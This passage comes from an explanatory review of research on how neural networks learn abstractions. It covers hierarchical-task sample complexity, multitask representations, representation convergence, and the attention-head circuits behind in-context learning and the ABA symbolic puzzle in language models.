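training examples, where *n* is the number of classes. In this case that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one input in 4,096. Networks with two layers did far worse. The number of examples they needed was proportional to the number of possible inputs, even to get their error down to 70% of what guessing would give. The evidence on two-layer networks is thinner, though, because the researchers tested them only on tasks with two levels and groups of two.

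The formula comes from the fact that synonymous pairs of features are equally common within a class, because they stand for the same higher-level feature. A network can therefore find synonyms by learning how strongly each pair predicts each class. With *v* features at each level, random rules make a pair's frequency in a class differ from the average by a relative amount of about 1/√(*mᴸ*/*mv*). Of the *P* training examples, only about *P*/(*nmv*) belong to that class and have that pair in a given place, so the network's estimate of the frequency has a relative error of about 1/√(*P*/(*nmv*)). The difference and the error are equal when *P* = *n* × *mᴸ*. With fewer examples, the error is larger than the difference, so the network can't reliably identify synonyms.

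Cagnetta and colleagues then swapped parts of an input for synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. The networks needed the same amount of training data to stop reacting to these swaps as to learn the task. Layers from the second onwards did not react to swaps at the lowest level, layers from the third onwards did not react to swaps one level up, and so on. So the networks had learned abstractions. They also composed them, since each layer groups the features the previous layer identified.

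In another version of the task, the researchers chose the rules so that every group of features was equally common in every class. The task still factored and the networks still had enough layers, but their error stayed close to that of guessing, even when they trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Deep networks also needed vastly more data on the ordinary task when the researchers trained them in a "lazy" regime, where a network's internal features hardly change. So besides a task that factors and enough layers, a network needs the hidden steps to leave a statistical trace in the data, and it needs training that can reshape its features in response.

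How much of this carries over to real data is uncertain. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, and estimate that a network would need roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Modern networks need a comparable number, but the researchers chose the numbers of levels and synonyms because they seemed reasonable. Real pictures also have ambiguous parts and no fixed number of levels.

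### Many tasks that share variables

A network may also learn an abstraction because several tasks depend on it. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, explain this with berries that vary in colour and shape. An animal that has learned to tell red from blue among round berries can do the same among long ones if its neural activity differs between red and blue in the same way whatever the shape. If each neuron responds only to a particular combination, such as "red and round", what the animal learned about round berries doesn't help with long ones.

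In their experiment, five continuous variables described each input. One network scrambled these variables into activity with about 190 dimensions, in which only about 4% of units responded to any given input. A second network received this activity and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task was to determine which side of a flat boundary the input was on, with the boundary placed at random in the space of the five variables.

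Johnston and Fusi then made up a new task of the same kind. They trained a linear classifier to solve it from the second network's last internal layer, using inputs from only one half of the space. They then tested the classifier on the other half. It did poorly when the network had learned one or two tasks, but was right more than 90% of the time when the network had learned eight.

A network trained on only one task can discard everything except the answer, so its activity collapses onto a line. When *P* tasks depend on *D* variables, the correct answers vary in roughly min(*P*, *D*) dimensions, and training strengthens a part of the network's activity with about that many dimensions. Once there are more tasks than variables, the network can solve every task by recovering the variables.

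This happens only if the tasks share the variables. Johnston and Fusi also created tasks by cutting the space into cells and labelling each cell yes or no at random. The answers to one such task were almost unrelated to the answers to another, and networks trained only on these tasks did not recover the five variables. But 15 ordinary tasks were enough to produce strongly abstract representations, even when the network had to learn more than 45 random tasks at the same time.

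The network had trained on inputs from the whole space, and only the classifier was restricted to half of it. The experiment therefore shows that a network can reuse its abstractions for new questions, but it doesn't show whether they would work on new kinds of input. It also involves little composition, because the answer is one step away from the variables. Still, it suggests why a language model might learn general concepts from a single training objective. Predicting the next word is a different task in a recipe, a chemistry lesson and a weather report, but all three tasks may depend on temperature.

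### Do different learners find the same abstractions?

If tasks determine which abstractions are worth learning, then networks with different designs should learn similar ones. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a broader version of this claim, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, the hypothesis is that for most systems in our world, a summary much simpler than the system contains the information that matters far away from it. It also holds that human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. The gas law, which Wentworth refers to in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, is an example of such a summary. Someone across the room can't track every molecule in a balloon, but its pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict nearly everything they could notice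 about it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two ideal learners that make the same predictions but may explain them by different hidden variables, and prove conditions under which one learner can be sure that its variables translate into the other's. An explanatory post, also called *Natural Latents*, illustrates the idea with two drawings. Alice draws green and purple lines, then sends Bob a copy with only the green ones, and he adds purple lines of his own. To predict Bob's picture from Alice's, you need to remember only the green lines and can forget her purple ones. You can read the green lines off either picture, and once you know them, you can learn nothing more about either picture from the other.

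The theorem applies when such a variable exists and the learners already agree in their predictions. Whether the world contains many such variables, and whether training finds them, are empirical questions. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore separate the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of those abstractions, which could be wrong even if the claim is true.

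In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea about neural networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that the representations of different networks converge as the networks grow and improve, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because they all approximate the statistical structure of the same world. The main evidence is neighbour overlap. Researchers pick one picture from a captioned set, then list the pictures that a vision model treats as most similar to it and the captions that a language model treats as most similar to its caption. They then count how many of the listed pictures have their own captions on the second list. The overlap tends to be larger for more capable models.

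*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. Other papers from 2026 disagree about how much of their structure converges. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance agreement. Neighbour overlap still rose with model size, but a measure that compares the whole arrangement of items mostly stopped rising, so they concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the trend, because it was applied to the best score over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that convergence extends beyond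 neighbourhoods to the links that connect the whole set of items, but gets much weaker as the test demands closer agreement on exact distances.

Different networks therefore seem to match fairly well in which things they represent as similar, and less well in how similar they represent them to be. The structure of the world may not be the only reason for this match, since large models also learn from much the same human-made text and photographs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the match may reflect spurious correlations. The match also doesn't show whether networks compose abstractions, because two networks can both place "crate" near "box" and use that similarity in entirely different ways.

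### The same skull from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of this, in which two networks produce the same output by very different means. The study used pictures from Picbreeder, a website where users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose which ones to breed from, and the site produced mutated offspring. Each picture comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels therefore also forms a picture, so researchers can see what that neuron contributes.

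One of these pictures is a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted its network into an ordinary layered one that did the same computation. They then gave a copy new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two skulls look identical, but the networks compute them differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output treats the two sides as mirror images, as if the network had learned each half of the face separately.

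Changing one weight at a time confirmed the difference. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the skull's mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do the same job, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other. They suspect that ordinary training tends to produce such representations in large models too.

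This is a problem for the argument from counting, because a more compact solution existed and the network had enough layers for it, but gradient descent didn't find it. But the experiment is a poor test of whether networks generalise. The network was trained on every pixel, so it never had to handle a new input, and it learned only one picture. Johnston and Fusi's networks did not recover the underlying variables from a single task either. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might come to represent symmetry, but they have not tested this. The bred network also had an advantage, since symmetry had appeared among its ancestors long before anything that looked like a skull.

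A wink is also a demanding test, because nothing in a single picture of a skull indicates that its eyes can close. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest description of the picture might not include a way to close them. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) reports that images evolved for structure of any kind had more disjointed features than images evolved for compositional structure.

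The evidence from language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, how many things someone has who owns three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. Its addition evidently depended on what it was adding, but six answers can't show whether it had two separate mechanisms or a single one that the mention of animals somehow disrupted. GPT-4 gets both questions right. As Kumar and colleagues point out, it might have unified its ways of adding, or it might only have seen enough examples to cover the cases it would otherwise get wrong. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still differ once someone intervenes on them.

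### Can gradient descent find the tidier solution?

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that it sometimes can. They kept the sparse wiring of the bred networks, reset the other weights and retrained them, and some of the resulting neurons were symmetric. They also started from densely connected networks, repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, and retrained what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. Removing the same number of weights in other ways didn't have this effect, so which connections remained mattered more than how many.

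Each picture also had a best number of layers, and networks a few layers shallower or deeper scored worse. A network therefore needs enough layers to run the steps in order, but extra layers can make training less likely to find those steps. To score a network, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. This test is crude because a weight that has no effect on the picture would pass it.

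Two of the researchers behind the skull experiment have since changed the training objective instead of the wiring. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a second network that compresses the main network's activity into a few numbers and then attempts to reconstruct it. The main network is trained both to do its task and to keep its activity easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetric neurons, though the result varied with the random starting weights and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

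The researchers also tried the method on grokking, where a network's accuracy on new cases can be checked. On division modulo 97, a transformer with weight decay alone typically needed 98,000 steps to generalise, and the best version of the new method needed 8,000. Without weight decay, the new method cut the typical number from 1,255,000 to 11,000, although two of the eight runs never generalised. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tuned its settings by trial and error and kept weight decay at a single value. In some settings, even a second network with fixed random weights made the transformer generalise two to three times faster, so part of the benefit may come from forcing activity into fewer dimensions. These results are still better evidence than the skull that regular internals matter, because the networks had to solve problems they had not seen.

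## How do language models learn a task from examples in the prompt?

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model answers "Yellow". Researchers have found several mechanisms that contribute to this in-context learning. The most literal one copies whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, and others do something similar with meanings instead of tokens.

### Copying a repeated sequence

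An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. To find the information to copy, it scores the query at the current position against the keys at all positions so far. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and writes the sum to the current position. The keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, while the values determine what it copies.

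Suppose a story has mentioned "the Dursleys", a name that the model reads as "D", "urs" and "leys", and has now reached "the Durs" for the second time. Two heads in different layers complete the name:

1. The earlier head copies to each position the identity of the token just before it. The position of the first "leys" now also holds the information that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", the later head searches for a position that came after "urs". The best match is the first "leys", so the head copies from there and makes "leys" more likely as the next token.

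The later head is an induction head. Its rule is [A][B] ... [A] → [B], and it works for any tokens. Researchers identify these heads by repeating a sequence of random tokens. The circuit composes two operations, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form it. But A has to be the same token both times, so an induction head doesn't help with the new words in the ABA puzzle.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads and similar attention heads might produce most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, in units called nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

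The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. The advantage of the 500th token jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer transformers developed neither. They then changed the design so that a head's keys could include information about the previous token, which makes the first of the two steps unnecessary. With this change, one-layer transformers also learned to use the context, and deeper ones learned it earlier. In small transformers with only attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the advantage.

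They did not run this last test on their large models, where the evidence was mostly that induction heads formed at the same time as the jump. They pointed out that the jump might come from a more general ability to combine layers, and that induction heads might be only one result of that ability.

They also found induction heads that did more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head attended to the English words whose meaning came next as the model produced French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lists with lines like "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines that paired the same categories, whatever their exact words. These are a few striking examples from one model, but they suggest that induction heads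 could apply the same lookup to more abstract features.

### Copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate attention heads for copying single tokens and whole words. A model may read "windowpane" as "window", "p" and "ane". To begin copying it, a token-copying head only needs to find "window", but a concept-copying head, which copies the whole word, should also make the later tokens more likely. The researchers therefore took each head's output from just before a repeated word, copied it into a prompt where the word had not appeared before, and measured the probability of the word's second token. The heads that raised this probability were mostly different from those best at copying random tokens. The token-copying heads attended to "window", while the concept-copying heads attended to "ane", the end of the word, where models tend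 to collect its meaning.

An experiment on Llama-2-7b tested what the concept-copying and token-copying attention heads each do. The prompts contained lists of ten words, each followed by a second list that translated the words, gave synonyms or antonyms, or repeated them. Removing the concept-copying heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but had no effect on copying nonsense. When the token-copying heads were removed instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still do the tasks about meaning. It could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because either group of heads is enough.

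When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-copying heads from a model and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased, changing "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". After the same removal, Llama-3-8b rewrote a loop in Python code as an equivalent single line. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that led one patient to read "canary" as "parrot".

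The copied meaning is not tied to a particular language. The researchers moved the outputs of 80 concept-copying heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian into one that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". This fits the definition of an abstraction well, because the same internal activity can represent a word in several languages. The separation between the two groups was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, one of the four models tested, and weaker for words that are a single token.

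### Storing the task in a vector

In that experiment, something other than the concept-copying heads must have made the model answer in Chinese. Feucht and colleagues could change the language but keep the meaning by patching a different group of heads, which carry what researchers call a function vector.

Two groups discovered such vectors at about the same time. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*) gave a model examples like "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", followed by a dummy question such as "Plum →". They saved the residual stream at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →", with no examples, and replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector. Across 18 tasks, the model kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with examples in the prompt. With neither the vector nor examples, its accuracy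 was 10 to 20%.

The vector could also override the examples in the prompt. When Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of picking the last item of a list but inserted the vector for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular heads. For antonyms, the procedure was:

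1. Give the model many prompts with correct pairs, such as "happy → sad", and record each head's average output at the end of the prompt.
2. Shuffle the answers, so that the pairs no longer show any task.
3. While the model reads a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much more likely the correct antonym becomes.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and choose the heads with the largest average effect.
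5. Add up the chosen heads' average outputs for antonyms. The sum is the function vector for that task.

Todd and colleagues chose ten of GPT-J's 448 heads and added the resulting vectors to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy averaged over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, counting only questions that the model got right with ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

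A function vector specifies a task but doesn't contain the answers. It has little effect when added in the last layers, which suggests that later parts of the model have to carry out the task. Todd and colleagues also had some success adding vectors for different tasks to get a vector for a combined task. This is a limited form of composition, although the researchers did the adding rather than the model.

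It is less clear how the model makes such a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted combination of the examples and acts like a single representative example. If so, the model has something closer to a typical example, such as "happy → sad", than to a statement of the rule. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that function vectors affect the answer but change when the format of the prompt changes.

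### Which heads does in-context learning need?

Induction heads and function vectors had each been proposed as the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every attention head both as an induction head and as a function-vector head, then took the top 2% for each. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the other five. But function-vector heads scored higher than most heads on the induction test, and induction heads scored fairly high on the function-vector test.

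This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy fell on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as after losing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The drop that earlier studies attributed to losing induction heads probably came from losing heads with both properties.

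The conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes partly from different definitions of in-context learning. They measure it by how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. This isn't surprising, since ordinary text repeats names and phrases far more often than it presents ten examples of a task.

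Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may still help a model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had high induction scores early on, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. Testing whether induction heads help would require removing them during training, which the researchers did not do.

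### One prompt, step by step

Function vectors are best suited to tasks the model already knows, such as producing antonyms. They do not explain how a model learns what a made-up label means. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies this in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In its example, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" has the label "bar", and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" has the label "foo". After a dozen such lines, the prompt ends with "I would not go back to that place" and an arrow. The model answers "bar", although its training could not have taught it that "bar" means a bad experience.

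The process in Qwen3-4B is as follows:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty writer heads copy the class of each sentence to the label after it. The position of "bar" after the complaint about the soup now holds both the label "bar" and the information that a negative sentence came before it.
2. At the final arrow, other heads represent the class of the new sentence, which is also negative.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety reader heads match this class against the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.
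4. Later parts of the model turn what the readers collected into a higher probability for "bar".

This closely resembles the circuit that completed "Dursleys". In both, an earlier head marks a position with what came before it, and a later head matches that mark and copies from that position. Here, though, the mark is a class of sentences rather than a particular token.

### Swapping labels and sentences

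Gao and Gao tested this account by changing one part of a prompt at a time. They measured the margin, which is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other.

Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt should reverse the answer, and in Qwen it changed the margin by −7.18 nats. Patching the keys and values at the label positions in every layer reproduced the change exactly, but Gao and Gao point out that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because nothing else in the prompt had changed. Patching only some of the keys and values was more informative. In Qwen, patching the values in the nine layers that contain most of the readers reproduced 86% of the effect. For the eight most selective readers, patching the values changed the margin by −2.16 nats, while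 patching the keys increased it slightly.

The sentence swap kept the labels the same but replaced one example's sentence with one from the other class, so that "foo" might follow a complaint. This lowered Qwen's margin by 2.87 nats, making the original answer about 18 times less likely relative to the other label. This time, the effect of the eight readers came from their keys (−0.55) rather than their values (+0.10). The model therefore stores the class in the keys, which affect which label a reader copies from, and the label in the values, which affect what it copies. Substituting a different sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, which is within the margin of error.

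In their first tests of the sentence swap on the other two models, the effect was much smaller (−0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and −0.23 in Llama). It was large in all three on the prompts they later used to measure how much passes through the readers. For that test, they copied only the outputs of twenty reader heads at the final arrow from the changed prompt into the original. The results with rare made-up words as labels were:

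| Change in margin (nats) | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the labels throughout (separate prompts) | −7.18 | −5.55 | −4.92 |
| Change the class of one sentence | −1.80 | −2.05 | −1.92 |
| Copy only the twenty readers' outputs | −1.08 | −2.16 | −0.86 |

The readers thus carried about 60% of the effect in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and 45% in Llama. With labels such as "foo" and "bar", they carried 54% of the effect in Llama. The readers are a major route in all three models, but these twenty heads leave about half of the effect in Llama unexplained.

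No single head is essential. Removing any one reader in Qwen reduces performance by at most 0.09 nats, but removing twenty together reduces it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads has almost no effect. Gao and Gao attribute this to each head's limited output, since none directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the answer. Limited output can't be the whole explanation, because strengthening three readers did not make up for removing the other seventeen.

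### When the model reads its examples

Most text contains no labelled examples, so copying a label after every arrow would usually be a mistake. In these models, a gate makes the readers copy mainly when some label has appeared more than once. Qwen gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

The gate works because the softmax weights must add up to 1. A reader with nothing to copy still has to put its attention somewhere, and most of it goes to the first position of the prompt. If we ignore other positions, the share that goes to labels of the matching class is

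*n*eᴸ / (*n*eᴸ + *k* + eˢ)

where *n* labels match, *k* labels do not, *L* is the score of a matching label and *S* is the score of the first position. (The labels that do not match have a score of 0.) Suppose two labels match and two don't, with *L* = 2 and *S* = 5. Only 9% of the attention goes to the matching labels. If the gate lowers *S* to 2, their share rises to 61%, although they match no better than before.

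Gao and Gao found a direction in the residual stream that has this effect. Adding it to prompts without repeated labels lowered the first position's score relative to matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Heads that detect repeated tokens supply about half of this signal in Qwen, and the source of the rest is unknown. The gate is much weaker in Llama, which gave a label on 67% of prompts with no repeated label, compared with 10% for Qwen.

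Another group of about two dozen heads suppresses the most recent label. The readers favour labels near the end of the prompt, and these "brake" heads compensate. Removing them from Qwen nearly tripled the average margin, raising it by 1.39 nats, but left the model biased towards the last label.

A formula like the one above, fitted to each head on prompts with twelve examples, also predicted attention well when each class had only one example. It failed on prompts with eighteen examples, overestimating the attention to matching labels for over 90% of heads. So the account of how readers divide their attention is incomplete even for this simple task.

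A stricter test is whether the identified heads are enough without the others. When Gao and Gao kept 79 heads in Qwen and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow, about 60% of the margin remained. With 110 more heads kept, the margin was at least as large as in the intact model. This circuit is fairly large, with 189 of the model's 1,152 heads. Because the test left all processing before the final arrow untouched, it shows that these heads can read the stored classes and labels, but not that the writer heads alone can store them.

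This account covers only short sentences, two classes, single-token labels and at most twelve examples. It doesn't cover instructions or long tasks, and Gao and Gao did not study how a model distinguishes between many classes. They found the same kinds of heads in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the heads they had identified still accounted for most of its ability to learn the task from examples after it was trained to follow instructions.

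### How abstract is the lookup?

The key in this lookup is a class, which can be as simple as a word ending. In some of Gao and Gao's prompts, made-up words ending in "-om" had one label and words ending in "-ak" had another. The same circuit also worked when the classes were animals and food, questions and statements, or good and bad experiences. The stored class is an abstraction, because two complaints may share no words and still lead the readers to the same labels. The model also composes, because the readers use what the writers stored.

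The examples seem to teach the model which label goes with a class it can already represent, rather than teaching it new classes. It never learned to sort words by their third letter or by whether they had an even number of letters, however many examples it saw, and Gao and Gao could not find these properties in its activity at the arrow with a linear test. When they wrote the missing class into the model's activity at both the labels and the final arrow, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could use a class that the model had failed to supply.

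What the model already knows about the labels can also counteract what it learns from the examples. Gao and Gao replaced the made-up labels with class names, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapped them, so that sentences about animals were labelled "food". In all three models, the examples and the ordinary meanings of the labels had about equally strong effects, so they nearly cancelled out when the labels were swapped. In larger Qwen models, the examples more clearly outweighed the ordinary meanings.

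Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval, with no step that resembles fitting a rule. That can't be true of every task, because a model that copied its answer from the examples would always fail the ABA puzzle. To solve the puzzle, a model has to find the right word by its role in the new line, which requires heads that work on variables and not only on classes of meaning.

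## Do language models turn words into abstract variables?

Yang and colleagues found that three groups of attention heads in Llama3-70B solve the ABA puzzle in sequence. The first identifies the role that the last word of each example plays, the second predicts which role comes next, and the third retrieves the word that has that role in the unfinished line.

### From words to roles and back

For the ABA puzzle, the steps are as follows:

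1. Symbol abstraction heads, mostly in early layers, act at the third word of each example. In "cat dog cat", the query from the last word matches the key of the first, so the head copies from there. But what it copies is mainly the position of that word in its line, rather than "cat". The third position now holds something like "same as the first word", and it would hold much the same after "sun pen sun".
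2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the next word. They attend to the third word of each example and copy the role they find there. The end of the prompt now holds the information that the next word has role A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, use that role as a query. In the unfinished line it matches "box", so they copy the word itself and make "box" more likely.

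Programmers call the last step indirection. The model first holds a pointer to the answer and then fetches whatever is stored where it points.

Yang and colleagues took the idea for the first step from the Abstractor, a modified transformer whose values carry no information about the input words. An ordinary transformer has to learn this property, which the Abstractor's designers built in.

### The same word in two roles

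With two examples, Llama3-70B got 95% of 2,000 puzzles right, but accuracy alone can't show that it uses roles. To test this, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts like these:

| | First example | Second example | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA prompt | cat dog cat | sun pen sun | box key | box |
| ABB prompt | dog cat cat | pen sun sun | key box | box |

The examples end in the same words in both prompts, but "cat" plays role A in one and role B in the other. The researchers ran the ABB prompt, saved a head's output at the last word of each example, and copied it to the same positions in the ABA prompt. This should change nothing if the head represents the word, but if it represents the role, the model should treat the examples as ABB and complete "box key ..." with "key". Neither original prompt has "key" as its answer, so the patch can't have just copied the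 answer from the ABB prompt.

They measured the effect with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

*s* = (*f*(*c*\*)[key] − *f*(*c*\*)[box]) − (*f*(*c*)[key] − *f*(*c*)[box])

Here *c* is the ABA prompt, *c*\* is the same prompt with the patch, and *f*(*c*)[key] is the logit of "key". The score is how much the patch raises the logit of "key" relative to the logit of "box". If "box" has a logit of 12 and "key" a logit of 8, and the patch changes them to 10.5 and 9, then the logit of "key" minus the logit of "box" goes from −4 to −1.5, so the score is 2.5. That makes "key" about 12 times as likely relative to "box" as before, although the model still answers "box".

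The researchers can also use the same pair of prompts to identify the symbolic induction heads by patching at the end of the prompt instead. At that position, the next role is A in one prompt and B in the other. Retrieval heads should have no effect in this test, since they produce "box" in both.

To find the retrieval heads, the researchers needed a pair of prompts in which the role stays the same and the word changes. Both prompts now have the ABA examples, but one ends in "box key ..." and the other in "key box ...". The next role is A in both, so patching a head that represents only the role should not change the answer, while patching a head that carries the word should change it from "box" to "key".

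The effects appeared in the predicted order and places. Roles mattered in early layers at the last word of each example, then in middle layers at the end of the prompt. The word itself mattered in later layers. The researchers then patched each of the model's 5,120 heads separately and kept those whose scores were too high to be explained by chance. Relatively few qualified, and each had only a small effect. Even the strongest symbol abstraction heads scored only about 0.5, which multiplies the likelihood of "key" relative to "box" by about 1.6. The model evidently spreads each step over several heads.

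### What the heads represent

Patching shows that a head affects the answer in the expected way. To check what these heads respond to, Yang and colleagues looked at where the heads attend and used representational similarity analysis on their outputs. They arranged each of 40 sets of words into four prompts, so that the same word could play either role. They compared the similarities between the heads' outputs with those expected if only the role mattered and those expected if only the word did.

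| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Correlation with roles | Correlation with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Last word of an example | The earlier word it repeats | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | End of the prompt | Last word of each example | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | End of the prompt | The answer in the unfinished line | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The model clearly switches from roles back to words, but the outputs of both the symbol abstraction heads and the symbolic induction heads still contain traces of word identity. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues therefore concluded that the model only approximates the three-step procedure. They later trained a simple linear classifier to read the role from the heads' outputs and tested it on prompts that shared no words with its training prompts. The classifier was right about 98% of the time for both groups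 of heads, so part of each output must represent the role in much the same way whatever the words are, even if other parts do not.

The model's representations also matched the role pattern more closely when it answered correctly. The outputs of its symbolic induction heads had an average correlation of 0.63 with that pattern for correct answers, compared with 0.49 for wrong ones. The difference was smaller for symbol abstraction heads, at 0.52 compared with 0.47.

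Yang and colleagues then removed heads from each group, starting with those that had the highest patching scores. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, the probability reached zero only after they had removed almost all of the model's heads.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the three groups of heads are both necessary and sufficient for the task. They have good evidence that the model needs these heads. But by "sufficient" they mean that changing the heads' outputs changes the answer as predicted, which is weaker than showing that the heads could solve the puzzle by themselves. Gao and Gao came closer to showing this for their labelling circuit by replacing the outputs of all the other heads at the final arrow. Yang and colleagues did not run a comparable test.

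### Symbolic induction heads and function vectors

Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads are essentially the same heads as function-vector heads. Despite their name, they are mostly not induction heads. Across all the heads in Llama3-70B, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with the function-vector score, but only 0.13 with the score on the usual test for induction heads. (The extended version of the paper gives 0.86 and 0.11.)

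We should expect a fairly high correlation because the two scores measure similar things. The researchers calculated the function-vector score on ABA and ABB puzzles, and in both tests they patched a head's output at the end of the prompt and measured how far this moved the model towards the answer the rule required. The result is more useful for what it suggests about what a function vector contains. In this task, the vector seems to specify which role to retrieve, although researchers disagree about how abstract function vectors are in general.

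When Yang and colleagues calculated the function-vector score at the last word of each example, it correlated with the symbol abstraction score (0.47) but hardly at all with the symbolic induction score (0.06). This suggests that the model works out the rule separately in each example, then combines the results into the function vector at the end of the prompt.

### One example or ten

Llama3-70B needs only two examples, so it is hard to watch the circuit develop. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies smaller models that need more. Gemma 2-2B solves 17% of ABA puzzles after one example, 93% after four, and 99% after ten. With more examples, it might use new heads or use the same heads more effectively.

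Wessel repeated the patching tests with one, two, four and ten examples and found all three groups of heads each time. In Gemma, four of the five strongest symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five throughout, and the strongest head's score on ABB puzzles rose from 0.9 to 7.4. The ranking was much less stable in Qwen 3-4B, where only one head stayed in the top five. Wessel used only pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the one-example result excludes the more numerous cases in which the circuit had failed.

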